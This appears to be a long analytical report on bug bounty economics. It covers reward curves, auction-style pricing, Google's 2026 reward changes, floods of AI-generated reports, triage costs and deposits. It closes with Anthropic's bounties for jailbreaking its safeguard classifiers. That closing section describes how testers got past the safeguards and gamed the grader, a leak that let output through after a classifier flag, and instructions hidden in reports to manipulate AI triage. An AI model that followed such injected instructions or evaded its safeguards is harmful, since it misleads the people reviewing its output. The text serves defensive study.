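Programmes that offer higher rewards also have to compete with newer programmes for researchers' attention. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) examines payments by 35 public programmes on HackerOne up to February 2016. Discoveries typically peaked within weeks of a launch and then declined roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. On that curve, a programme receives about 40% as many valid reports in its tenth month as in its first. The pattern varied between programmes, and the rate of discoveries in Twitter's programme stayed almost constant.

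Average rewards rose as a programme went on, but not enough to offset an individual's falling chance of reaching each further find in that programme. Maillart and colleagues estimated that the chance of a person reaching a *k*th find in one programme falls as *k*^−1.85, while the total reward for *k* finds rises as *k*^1.40. The product of the two falls as *k*^−0.45, so by the tenth find it is about a third of its starting value. For someone who moves between programmes, the chance falls as *k*^−1.05 and the total reward rises as *k*^1.24, so the product rises slowly, as *k*^0.19.

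This fits Brady and colleagues' observation that testers soon reach diminishing returns. But the data contain only successful finds, not hours of work. A person who stops after three bugs may have been unable to find a fourth, or may have left because another company launched a programme that week. In the first case the company needs new testers, while in the second better pay might bring the person back.

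There is direct evidence that new programmes draw testers away from existing ones. In the researchers' regression, each programme launched in a given month was associated with one to two fewer reports at every existing programme that month. Higher rewards at the new programmes had a statistically significant effect in only one version of the analysis, and that effect was weak. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, older programmes lost fewer reports per launch than younger ones, perhaps because most of their testers who were willing to switch had already left.

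Maillart and colleagues advise companies to recruit people who have not yet tested the product instead of working hard to keep past winners. They found that the number of bugs grew as *h*^1.10 for *h* testers, so a programme with twice as many testers found slightly more than twice as many bugs. This pattern across programmes doesn't prove that a developer can double its finds by doubling its invitations, because a product with more bugs may attract more testers.

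They also suggest treating a major update like a launch, by telling testers what has changed and temporarily raising rewards. This suits a developer that tests before release. When the payment company adds international transfers, it could invite a second group of testers and, for three weeks, pay a bonus for flaws in that feature. It should keep part of its budget for this instead of spending everything on the first rush of reports.

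### Letting the price rise until someone reports

A developer rarely knows how hard the flaws in its product are to find, so any fixed reward is partly a guess. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposes measuring a product's security by the cost of breaking into it, which the developer can track from the start of testing until it retires the product. Schechter also proposed a market in which the developer offers testers a reward that changes over time. In *Bug Auctions* (2004), Ozment argued that this market is best understood as an auction, and used auction theory to make it more efficient and harder to manipulate.

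A bug auction has one buyer and many possible sellers, so the price rises until a seller accepts it, whereas in a Dutch flower auction the price falls until a buyer accepts it. In Ozment's design, as Maillart and colleagues summarise it, the reward at time *t* is *R₀ + εt*, where *R₀* is the starting reward and *ε* is the amount added in each period. Only the first person to report a flaw earns anything.

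Suppose the payment company starts at $1,000 and adds $500 a day. Anyone who finds an easy flaw reports it almost immediately, for fear that somebody else will report it first. The company pays about $1,000 and can then reset the reward. A harder flaw becomes worth searching for only when the reward is higher. In principle, the company pays a lot only for hard flaws, so it avoids some of the cost of Google-style increases, which also raise the reward for bugs that would have been reported anyway.

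Customers can also use an unclaimed reward to judge how secure a product is. If a $50,000 reward has been available for weeks, probably none of the testers who knew about it could find a flaw for much less. A buyer comparing two payment apps could use this figure, since the number of past bugs is a poor guide to how hard the next one is to find.

The weakness is that testers gain by waiting. A tester who has already found a flaw can report it today, or wait for another $500 and risk losing the reward. If there is a 5% chance each day that someone else reports the flaw, waiting raises the tester's expected payout until the reward reaches about $9,500, on day 17. If the daily risk is 10%, it does so until about $4,500, on day 7. With few rivals, the reward may climb for weeks while a tester withholds a flaw, and customers would mistake the unclaimed reward for evidence of security. Testers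 could make this worse by agreeing to wait together.

Auctions therefore suit an unreleased product with many competing testers better than a product in use. A two-week wait before launch takes time but exposes no users. The company would still need to set a maximum price and a closing date early enough to leave time for repairs. Maillart and colleagues point out that choosing *R₀* and *ε* is also difficult, because the developer doesn't know how much work it takes to find a flaw, how many people are searching, or how often they will find the same flaws.

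### Google's 2026 changes to Android and Chrome

Google changes its rewards by hand instead, and it changed Chrome's twice within six months in 2026. It paid over 700 researchers a record of more than $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. By spring 2026, AI tools had made many flaws much cheaper to find, and Google responded by widening the gap between its top and ordinary rewards.

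Google raised its largest Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million. To earn it, a researcher must take over the Titan M security chip in a Pixel phone without the owner touching anything, and keep control afterwards. The reward for doing so without lasting control rose from $500,000 to $750,000. Google also narrowed what it pays for in the Linux kernel, the core of Android. It now focuses on the parts it maintains, but a flaw elsewhere can still qualify if the researcher proves it is exploitable on Android or a Google device (SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*).

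Google cut Chrome's base reward for a memory flaw to $500, and pays more for flaws that are easier to reach or exploit. Some researchers found that particular rewards had fallen to a tenth of their previous value. Google also dropped bonuses it had introduced in 2025, but kept the $250,000 maximum for a full chain, a series of flaws that together get an attacker through all of the browser's defences.

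*Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) quotes an announcement in which Google said that AI had made long write-ups effortless and that its own tools could now explain bugs and suggest repairs. Google therefore wanted short reports containing little more than a file that reproduces the bug. It expected its total payments to rise in 2026 despite the lower rewards for single reports.

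The expected-pay model supports most of this reasoning. If AI reduces a search from 40 hours to four, a much smaller reward will attract the same tester. Google was also finding far more Chrome bugs itself, so a typical outside report was less likely to add anything. Neither change applied as strongly to attacks on a security chip. If the elasticity of 0.21 for all bugs held for Chrome, halving rewards would lose only about a tenth of the reports. But that estimate comes from a reward increase at a different programme, before AI tools became common. Testers may feel cheated by a cut and react more strongly to it than they would to a rise.

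On 13 October Google partly reversed the cut. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google raised the base reward to $2,000 and introduced rewards of up to $20,000 for flaws that let an attacker control what the browser writes to memory. Google also brought back a $2,000 bonus for people who build new fuzzers for Chrome. Reports of medium-severity flaws unrelated to memory now earn a flat $2,000 if they include a fix or directly help to develop one, according to *Google передумала экономить на хакерах. Награды за дыры Chrome выросли вчетверо* (Antipov, 2026). The new rates were still lower than those before the spring.

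The increases suggest that the first cut was too large for complex flaws. Google raised rewards most for bugs whose danger a researcher can demonstrate, and for work such as fuzzers and repairs that continues to help after the report. Judging whether the new rewards worked better than the old ones would require comparing the number of reports before and after each change.

AI is also reducing the cost of difficult attacks. The security company XBOW used an OpenAI model to build a full-chain attack on Chrome in six days, and Google paid it a record $250,000 (Cubbins (2026), in *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*). That is more than $41,000 a day, before subtracting the cost of computing and failed attempts. If others can repeat this, the reward will attract many more teams until the remaining chains become harder to find. Google may then be able to lower its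 top price too, but in November it was still adding large rewards, including $250,000 for design flaws in Google Cloud that give an attacker full administrative control (Arghire (2026), in *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*).

Lower rewards don't solve every problem that easier searching creates. On 1 October, Google halted its open-source bounty, one of the two comparison programmes in the 2024 study, because AI had produced a large number of reports, most of them invalid (Monitor's *Google ukinil program nagrajevanja odkritih ranljivosti v odprti kodi*).

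### Distortions and their remedies

Testers respond to the exact rules of a reward, and some of the responses leave the developer worse off.

A tester may hold back a flaw in the hope of a higher reward, as researchers once did with previews of Internet Explorer. Chrome's changes could encourage this, because a tester who found a memory flaw in May and kept it until October could have earned four times the base reward. Google reduced the problem by applying the new rates to reports it had received after 30 April and not yet assessed. Researchers whose reports it had already settled did not benefit, so some of them still earned less than if they had waited. A developer can also promise to top up any reward if it raises its rates within, say, 90 days, and it should avoid announcing increases in advance.

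A large reward for a full chain can also delay reports, since a tester who has found two of the three necessary flaws may withhold both until they find the third. The developer can ask testers to report each flaw as soon as they find it, and count it towards the larger reward if they later complete the chain.

**Splitting.** If the payment app is missing the same permission check on twelve pages, a tester can send twelve reports and ask for twelve rewards. Developers usually prevent this by paying once for each underlying cause. Google's reviewers turn reports into bugs for the product teams and merge those that come from the same problem. However, a tester who is paid only for the first page has no reason to mention the other eleven. A bonus for a complete list costs less than twelve rewards and helps the programmers fix all the pages together.

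**Chasing easy finds.** When every valid flaw earns a reasonable sum, testers can earn more by running a scanner over many products than by studying one of them for a month. When Google raised its rewards in 2024, it countered this by leaving the lowest ones almost unchanged, although the share of low-severity bugs still rose slightly. A developer can exclude anything its own scanner already detects and put the money saved into rewards for the results ranked highest in its threat model. A deposit that testers lose on junk reports does little to discourage valid but trivial findings, because it targets invalid ones.

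**Leaks from insiders.** A programmer who knows about an unrepaired flaw can pass it to a friend and split the reward. The temptation grows with the reward, since half of $101,010 is a good annual salary in much of the world. Google closes a report if its staff had already found the flaw and begun work on it, which removes the profit from leaking recorded flaws. This rule also requires testers to trust the company, because a dishonest one could claim it already knew about every expensive flaw. A developer can earn that trust by giving a platform or auditor dated copies of its internal list of flaws. The rule doesn't help if an insider plants a flaw or never records one, so for large rewards the developer should check who wrote the faulty code, who reviewed it, and whether either has a connection to the finder.

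Brokers who supply attackers often offer orders of magnitude more than bounties do, according to Wang and colleagues, but only for a much narrower range of flaws. Most developers can't outbid them. A developer who matched the brokers' price would also have to pay it to all the honest researchers who would have reported for less.

Sellers care about how quickly and reliably they are paid, as well as the price. Maillart and colleagues recommend making legitimate sales quick and predictable, and compare this to Apple's music shop, which drew customers away from illegal downloads by being cheap and convenient. A researcher may prefer $20,000 within two weeks to a larger offer from a stranger who might never pay. Quick, predictable payment is unlikely to persuade an unscrupulous seller whose flaw is worth $1 million.

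Defenders can also make attackers' purchases less useful, because an attack stops working once the developer repairs the flaw behind it. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which describes a model of this market, concludes that defenders can deplete attackers' stock of unknown flaws more efficiently by paying for discovery tools and techniques than by buying individual flaws. Known rates of rediscovery make this plausible. If most flaws have only one finder, buying them one by one will seldom remove the flaw an attacker holds, whereas a new tool can search the whole product for flaws of the same kind. Chrome's fuzzer bonus pays for this kind of work, although $2,000 is small compared with the rewards for a single serious flaw.

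Since many brokers don't buy flaws in beta software, a developer can also avoid much of this competition by offering a good reward before launch.

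## Sorting valid reports from invalid ones

A reward attracts bad reports as well as good ones, and the developer has to check them all to tell them apart. In 2026, AI tools made reports so easy to produce that several well-known bounty programs stopped paying, closed or began to limit submissions.

### From report to repair

Suppose a tester reports the double refund to the payment company. The triager, the employee who checks the report, first tries to reproduce the flaw on a clean copy of the current build. Because this flaw depends on timing, the triager should run the tester's script a few dozen times before concluding that it doesn't work. The script comes from a stranger and could be malicious, so the triager should run it on an isolated machine that holds nothing valuable.

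*Agents vs. agents* describes how Elastic, which makes search and monitoring software, handles reports to its bug bounty. When Elastic tried to reproduce reports that had passed its initial analysis, about half proved valid. The others often failed because the tester had used an old version without the latest fixes, or because the product was behaving as it should under the tester's settings.

The triager then checks whether the company already knows about the flaw. They have to compare flaws by cause, because one tester may report double refunds and another negative balances when a single missing check produces both.

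Elastic rates severity by asking who the realistic attacker is, whether that person already has equivalent access, and whether the flaw appears only under unusual settings. Any customer could exploit the double refund with the standard app, so it rates high. A report that an administrator can read every balance rates low if administrators are supposed to have that access. Elastic found that both people and AI systems tend to adopt the severity a report claims, so the triager should choose a rating before reading the tester's.

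The company then sets the payment from its published table and passes the flaw to a programmer, along with the script, which can become a permanent test. Finally, it tells the tester the result and the reason. The curl team, which makes a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, handles this well. A person acknowledges each report, and the team explains any rejection. After dealing with a report, the team publishes it, valid or not, so outsiders can judge whether the decision was fair.

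### Delays and errors that drive testers away

A tester whose valid report is rejected loses the whole reward. If a company rejects one valid report in five, its $10,000 reward is worth an average of $8,000 to a tester who has found a real flaw. The company would have to offer $12,500 to attract the same testers as a company that offers $10,000 and makes no such mistakes.

Testers particularly distrust the verdict "duplicate", because they usually can't see the earlier report. The bounty for Firedancer, software that helps run the Solana blockchain, addresses this in its terms on the bounty platform Immunefi. The Firedancer team must show evidence that it already knew about a flaw, or else treat the report as valid and pay.

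Unclear payments also discourage researchers. GitHub (2026), the site where many programmers store their code, replaced its reward ranges with one fixed sum per severity level because the ranges had created uncertainty for researchers and extra work for its staff. It also promised faster responses and clearer reasons for severity ratings. These promises reflect what GitHub thinks matters to researchers, but it gives no figures for how many researchers it had lost, so we can't tell how much each promise matters to them.

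Appeals can be slow too. Curl fixed a flaw in December 2025 but refused to list it in the public CVE catalogue, and a tester disputed the refusal in February 2026. MITRE, which settled the dispute, asked curl for its reasoning three times and upheld the refusal on 24 June.

### What a low valid share costs

Suppose the payment company receives 1,000 reports, 5% of them are valid, and each takes two hours to check. The company spends 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person, to find 50 valid flaws. That is 40 hours of checking per valid flaw:

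*hours per valid flaw = hours per report ÷ share of reports that are valid*

If the volume then doubles and the valid share halves, the company still gets 50 valid reports but needs 4,000 hours to find them, or 80 hours each. The number of reports affects the total hours but doesn't appear in the formula for hours per valid report, which depends on the valid share.

The table also includes repair work, assumed to take 30 hours per flaw, and a case in which the number of reports doubles but many more of them are valid.

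| Reports received | Valid flaws | Hours of checking | Checking per valid flaw | Hours of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, of which 5% valid | 50 | 2,000 | 40 | 1,500 |
| 2,000, of which 2.5% valid | 50 | 4,000 | 80 | 1,500 |
| 2,000, of which 15% valid | 300 | 4,000 | 13 | 9,000 |

In the last row, triage looks most efficient, but the programmers have six times as much to repair. Two hours per report may be too high an estimate, since a senior engineer at Elastic spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical one. At one hour each, the checking figures halve and the repair figures stay the same.

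### The programmes that cut back in 2026

Curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports on 31 January. Its bug bounty had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since April 2019, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, called it quite successful. He ended it to reduce what he called "terror reporting", a flow of junk reports that had become intense during 2025. Curl moved its reporting to GitHub, found GitHub's system unsuitable, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March without rewards. In late November, its policy still ruled out any payment.

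The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that had paid for flaws in open-source software since 2013, stopped taking submissions on 27 March. It had given 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project that fixed the flaw. Internet Bug Bounty (2026) explains that AI had changed the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them. The fund was still closed to new reports in June. Its pause also stopped payments at Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the volunteer project has no budget of its own for rewards but still accepts reports.

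In April the file-sharing company Nextcloud suspended payments because of the number of illegitimate AI-generated reports, according to heise's *Due to AI*.

In June, Apple limited how many reports each researcher can have open at once. Ticong (2026) reports in *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* that Apple has not disclosed the limit and that researchers who reach it apparently wait 30 days unless Apple lets them submit more. Apple can also pause a researcher's open reports for 180 days if the researcher repeatedly submits AI findings without testing them. The limit was still in force in early August.

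GitHub split its programme in two for reports submitted from 27 July. It said its queue was growing and it wanted to reduce low-effort and AI-generated reports. Anyone can submit to the public programme, which pays $250 for a low-severity flaw and $10,000 for a critical one. The invitation-only programme, which GitHub describes as permanent, pays $1,000 for a low-severity flaw and at least $30,000 for a critical one.

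In March, Google began to demand stronger proof for some reports to its open-source bounty, such as a reproduction in its fuzzing system, because many AI-written reports described impossible attacks or trivial bugs (CSO Online, *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, 2026). On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities, citing a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). The programme still accepts reports about the software supply chain, such as attacks on the way Google builds its code (Poireault, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

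### False reports and true ones

Accounts of these closures often conflate a flood of false reports, which wastes reviewers' time, with true reports arriving faster than programmers can fix the flaws. Paganini, for example, attributes the Internet Bug Bounty's pause to an overwhelming number of AI-generated reports, but the fund didn't complain about false reports in its own statement. Google and Nextcloud, by contrast, complain mainly about false ones.

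Curl has had both problems, one after the other. In April, Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI tools became common. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Curl then fixed 22 vulnerabilities in a single October release.

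The quality of curl's reports could have improved because curl stopped paying for them, because it returned to HackerOne at about the same time, or because much better AI models had appeared in February. Google was still receiving mostly invalid reports in October, while offering up to $31,337, which fits the idea that rewards attract invalid reports. But curl and Google's projects differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish that. Curl's experience shows that ending rewards won't necessarily reduce the number of reports.

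The share of valid reports also doesn't show how many of the rest describe real bugs. About 43% of the reports curl received earlier in 2026 described a real bug that wasn't a security problem. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) sorts 45 findings from an AI scanner. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one gave advice that would have created the flaw it warned about. A bounty would count 40 of the 45 as invalid, although 36 of those helped curl improve its code.

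A tool with a low success rate can also produce a very good report. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's OSS Scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in years, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. Curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. A rule rejecting reports from tools with low success rates could have excluded this one.

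### HackerOne's November figures

HackerOne says the platforms can cope. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), published in November, shows that the third quarter of 2026 was HackerOne's busiest ever, with 130% more reports than a year earlier and 22% more than the previous quarter. In October, HackerOne processed about 2.4 times as many reports as a year before and validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. AI agents now handle close to half of all reports by closing clear cases of spam, duplicates and harmless findings. If a tester comments on an automatic closure, a person reviews it.

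HackerOne sells this service, and Lee runs the operations he describes. The figures are still plausible, and if accurate, they show progress. A rise of 130% means 2.3 times as many reports, so HackerOne's processing roughly kept up with incoming reports. The figures don't show how much of an earlier backlog remains.

They also measure speed, not accuracy, since a wrongly closed report leaves the queue as fast as a correctly closed one. Lee writes that the agents match or beat human analysts on simple verdicts, but gives no error rate and doesn't report what share of submissions were valid. Review on request will catch some mistakes, but testers who don't understand the rejection, or who have moved on to another programme, may never request it.

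The best outside data come from Elastic, a HackerOne customer that also uses its write-up to promote its own workflow product. Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. It built an AI system that costs about $2 a report, and the system's recommendations matched past human decisions on 85% of 764 reports.

Agreement with people can overstate how well a program sorts reports. If only 5% of reports were valid, a program that rejected everything would agree with people 95% of the time. Elastic's results on a smaller sample of 300 reports are more informative because they include precision, the share of accepted reports that deserved acceptance. After five rounds of adjustment, accuracy had risen from 75% to 84% and precision from 52% to 68%. People had therefore rejected about a third of the reports the system would have accepted.

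Rejecting a valid report is the more dangerous error, and Elastic doesn't publish how often the system does this. The accuracy and precision it does publish could fit either a useful system or one that rejects most valid reports. Counting every verdict as a yes or no, we estimate that the system missed about 12% of the valid reports if 30% of the sample was valid, and about 62% if only 20% was.

Elastic has a person make the final decision on every report and writes that it isn't comfortable with AI closing them alone. Checking the AI's rejections adds little time. Suppose the AI rejects 700 of the payment company's 1,000 reports, and a person spends five minutes checking each rejection and two hours on each of the other 300. The total is about 660 hours, of which the five-minute checks take 58, compared with 2,000 hours if a person spent two hours on every report. If a company skips those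 checks and the AI wrongly rejects a report of a serious flaw, the company may never hear about that flaw again.

AI triage also gives attackers a new target, because they can hide instructions in a report for the AI to raise the severity or reveal internal information. Elastic's AI therefore can't post messages or approve payments. It writes an analysis, which separate software attaches to the report for a person to read.

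### Proof, identity and reputation

Requiring a working example is the best filter against false reports, because the tester has to check the flaw before reporting it. An AI tool can write a persuasive description of a flaw that doesn't exist, but it can't easily write a script that makes a sound program fail. Immunefi's *Audit Comp*, the rules of a Firedancer testing contest, excludes reports without steps to reproduce the flaw and reports that show only that an attacker could reach a piece of code. Nextcloud asks for screenshots, which are weaker proof because anyone can fake them and the company can't run them.

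This rule can exclude people who notice a serious flaw but can't write an attack. It also works poorly for some flaws, such as the faulty vote proofs that researchers found by reading the Swiss code. The payment company could accept either a script or a precise argument that points to the faulty lines, and have a specialist review the arguments.

Even when a report includes a working example, the team has to decide whether the flaw could harm anyone. Stenberg describes AI-found flaws in curl that depend on strange combinations of options no real application would use.

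Identity checks mainly stop one person from submitting under many names. Since the third quarter of 2026, HackerOne has required testers to verify their identity before they report to a paid programme, while its unpaid disclosure programmes remain open to everyone. The check makes bans and limits harder to evade, but an honest, identified person can still send nonsense. The requirement may also deter testers who prefer to stay anonymous, and Stenberg notes that many of curl's reporters use pseudonyms.

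Limits based on reputation use a better predictor of whether a report will be valid, since someone whose last ten reports were valid will probably send another valid one. GitHub's public programme allows people without a sufficient record up to four initial reports, which is enough for a newcomer who has found one real flaw.

GitHub's split creates some odd incentives. A single critical finding qualifies a tester for the invitation-only half. A newcomer who has found two critical flaws would earn $20,000 by reporting both at once, but might earn $40,000 by reporting one and holding back the other until the invitation arrives. GitHub could fix this by paying the higher rate for anything a tester reported shortly before qualifying. Seven low-severity findings also qualify a tester, so the rule rewards some of the trivial reports that GitHub wants to discourage.

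Apple's limit on open reports is cruder, because it counts reports regardless of quality. Bynario, a seven-person start-up in Milan, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 possible flaws in macOS in three weeks and reached the limit, so it couldn't report a flaw in Screen Sharing that could expose protected files. Apple eventually contacted the team, fixed the flaw and credited Bynario's founder. The case also shows why Apple wanted a limit, since one small team could produce 50 claims faster than anyone could check them. A developer that sets a limit should let testers choose which reports to put first, and give them a separate way to send one urgent report with a working example.

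### Deposits

A deposit charges the tester for a wrong report. Firedancer asks for 1 SOL, a unit of Solana's currency, with each one. Let *R* be the reward, *D* the deposit, and *p* the chance that the developer accepts the report. If the developer returns the deposit on valid reports, sending one is worth:

*p × R − (1 − p) × D*

This is positive when *p* is greater than *D ÷ (R + D)*. With a deposit of 1 SOL, worth $73, and a reward of $5,000, the break-even chance is 73 ÷ 5,073, or about 1.4%. If the developer keeps the deposit in every case, the break-even chance is *D ÷ R*, or about 1.5%.

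Someone who uses an AI tool to send 1,000 reports, of which 1% are valid, would earn $50,000 and lose about $72,000 in deposits. If 2% were valid, the same person would make a profit of more than $28,000. The deposit therefore stops only the worst reports. In the example where 5% of reports are valid, sending an average report would still be quite profitable. The payment company would need a refundable deposit of about $263 to make sending such a report unprofitable.

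The deposit also deters least when the reward is largest. If the reward is $50,000, a $73 deposit deters only reports with less than about a 0.15% chance of success. If the reward is $250, it deters those with less than about a 23% chance. A developer that wants the same threshold for every report has to raise the deposit with the claimed severity.

For someone with a confirmed flaw and plenty of money, $73 is a small risk. Requiring it excludes people who can't spare the money, including students and testers in poor countries, and anyone who doesn't own cryptocurrency or know how to send it. It also discourages customers who find a flaw by chance and want to help the company. Testers who doubt the company's fairness have the most reason not to report, because they would lose money as well as the reward if the company wrongly rejected their report.

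A developer that keeps the deposits makes this distrust worse, since it profits from each rejection. The bounty for Ethereum, another blockchain, avoids this by requiring testers to "burn" a sum, which destroys the money so nobody receives it. Ethereum gives no refunds, even for valid reports, and doesn't reply to reports that lack a working example, so an honest tester who misjudges the rules loses the money and gets no explanation. A fairer version would return the deposit for duplicates and for ordinary bugs reported in good faith. Firedancer's rule about proving duplicates protects testers in a similar way.

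The payment company probably doesn't need a deposit before launch. Lee reports that the 2026 surge affected public programmes more than private ones, and that programmes covering open-source code received even more reports, many of them duplicates, because many people ran similar tools on the same files. A company with closed code and twenty invited testers can stop inviting anyone who sends junk reports.

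### When repairs fall behind

Proof requirements, identity checks and deposits don't help when valid reports arrive faster than people can fix the bugs, and may let more of those reports through. Solving that problem requires reducing the work of repair or spreading it among more people.

Stenberg asks testers to send a patch with the report. He thinks even an imperfect patch is useful, because it helps the team understand the flaw and saves time. Google still pays for security improvements to its open-source projects through a separate programme, and directs people there while its bounty is paused. The Internet Bug Bounty's 20% share for projects was based on the same idea, but the fund concluded it needed to reconsider its incentives.

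Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg made the change because the maintainers were close to exhaustion, and he admits that it gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. The risk is limited because the team had rated more than 90% of recent submissions below high severity.

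Curl had also refused all vulnerability reports during July. Stenberg wrote afterwards that the maintainers had recovered and returned to neglected work, and that no emergency had occurred. He couldn't tell whether attackers had benefited. If someone had tried to report September's serious flaw on 1 July, the report would have waited more than a month while people kept using the faulty version.

A developer can stop inviting new testers before release without exposing customers, as long as it does so before repairs pile up. If the payment company has two engineers and three weeks for repairs, it has about 240 hours, enough to fix eight flaws at 30 hours each. Once it has a backlog of eight confirmed flaws that must be fixed before launch, it should stop inviting new testers until it finds more engineers or moves the launch date.

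## Bounties for the safeguards of AI models

A triager can check whether the payment app refunds the same payment twice by running the tester's script. For a jailbreak, the tester submits a method and the answers it produced, and the developer has to judge whether those answers are dangerous enough to pay for. Anthropic and OpenAI have both set up red-team bounties that pay based on this judgment.

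### Where the comparison with software holds

Most of the advice about software bounties also applies to bounties for AI safeguards. The developer still needs to set a clear scope and offer a reward that covers the tester's time, and outsiders can bring habits that the developer's own testers lack.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to defining success. The double refund either happens or doesn't, but a jailbroken model may give an answer too vague to use. The answer may also be wrong, because some attacks make the model less capable. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured this loss by giving Claude Opus 4 graduate-level science questions. The model answered 74% correctly in normal use, but only 49% under one attack and 32% under another. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. Someone who used the second attack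 might get past the safeguards and still learn little.

A model's answers also vary between runs, because it normally generates text partly at random. Suppose a method gets an answer to each question 80% of the time, and the bounty asks eight questions. The method will get all eight answers only 17% of the time with one attempt per question, but 94% of the time with three. The same method could win or lose depending on how many attempts the rules allow, so the developer should state that number in the scope.

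Developers fix a jailbreak by retraining the model or adding a filter instead of issuing a patch, and the fix may block harmless questions too. A model that refused every request would resist every jailbreak, so a bounty result means little unless the developer also publishes how many ordinary requests the safeguards refused during the test.

Finally, proof that an attack works may itself be dangerous. The double-refund script does no harm on a test system, but a successful attack on biological safeguards produces the information they are meant to withhold and leaves the tester with a copy. The developer can reduce this danger by choosing testers and questions carefully, but can't eliminate it without giving up the proof.

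### Turning an unsafe answer into a payable result

Anthropic's solution uses a fixed set of questions, a marking scheme and a pass mark. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in the company's first bounty for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic gave testers ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, chosen so that the questions themselves revealed nothing dangerous. It also asked a model without safeguards the same questions. An AI system then used that model's answers to write a rubric for each question, listing the key information a good answer contains.

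A second AI system then graded each tester's answer by how much of that information it contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. The reward rose with the number of questions a tester's method got answered.

The pass mark gives testers and staff a rule they can both apply, but it is a rough measure of danger. Suppose the forbidden question were how to bake a wedding cake, and the unguarded model's answers averaged ten points, so that a tester's answer would need five to pass. An answer that named five ingredients would pass even though nobody could bake the cake from it, while one that explained only the four hardest steps in perfect detail would fail.

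The choice of questions matters as much as the pass mark. In the first programme, testers answered the easiest question more than 30 times in their reports and the hardest only four times. A developer could make its safeguards look much stronger or weaker by changing a few questions. Sharma and colleagues recommend questions that a real attacker would need answered.

Giving testers feedback was another compromise. For most of the programme, they learned which of their answers had passed and could then submit once more. A criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Feedback makes the test usefully harder for the safeguards, but it also lets testers learn which dangerous answers are good, so Anthropic had reason to withhold the exact scores and to consider applicants' ethical judgement.

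### Anthropic's first programme

Anthropic's August 2024 bounty covered an unreleased system that used classifiers as safeguards. Anthropic had trained them on large numbers of examples, which an AI model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One classifier read the user's request, and another read the answer as the guarded model produced it and could stop it partway.

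About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405. Sharma and colleagues count 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and the classifiers blocked at least three of those requests. These testers could earn up to $15,000 per report. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports.

No report contained answers to all ten questions, even when the researchers required only half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. By that standard, nine reports contained answers to more than six questions. When the researchers required the full detail, no report contained answers to more than five, and the most successful tester got answers to six across all their reports combined.

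Anthropic investigated one report that seemed to contain a universal jailbreak and found a fault in the software that delivered the answers. After the classifier flagged an answer as harmful, the software could still send the tester up to 128 more tokens. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this conventional flaw, so a developer should open the whole system to testers, in the form it plans to release.

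The prototype would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service, too much for a commercial product. This weakens the evidence provided by the absence of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later built a version that increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but the testers in this programme had not attacked it.

The pay may also have limited the testers' effort. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour. A specialist who can earn far more on contract would need another reason to take part. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that testers might have found stronger attacks with enough incentive, since they could collect their money once the answers they obtained were half as detailed as the unguarded model's.

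Many of the best reports exploited the grader more than the safeguards. Some testers reworded the questions until they seemed innocent. Others obtained very long answers that scored well because of their length. The researchers believe many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. That is good news about the classifiers, but it means Anthropic paid partly for flaws in its own grading. A developer should have experts read a sample of winning answers and change the rubric when high scores stop matching real danger.

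Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much partial success would help an attacker whose project has many steps. They gave the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on the best tester's six out of ten. If only detailed answers were useful, the attacker would get through ten steps about 0.6% of the time. They call their model illustrative, and it assumes the steps are independent and equally hard. A real attacker could look up the easy steps elsewhere and use the jailbreak only for the rest, so the true protection is probably smaller.

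### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration system that also guarded against questions about chemical weapons. The challenge had eight levels with one question each. Before the challenge, Anthropic had automatically tested a chemical-weapons version of the classifiers on 10,000 jailbreak prompts. The share that succeeded fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them.

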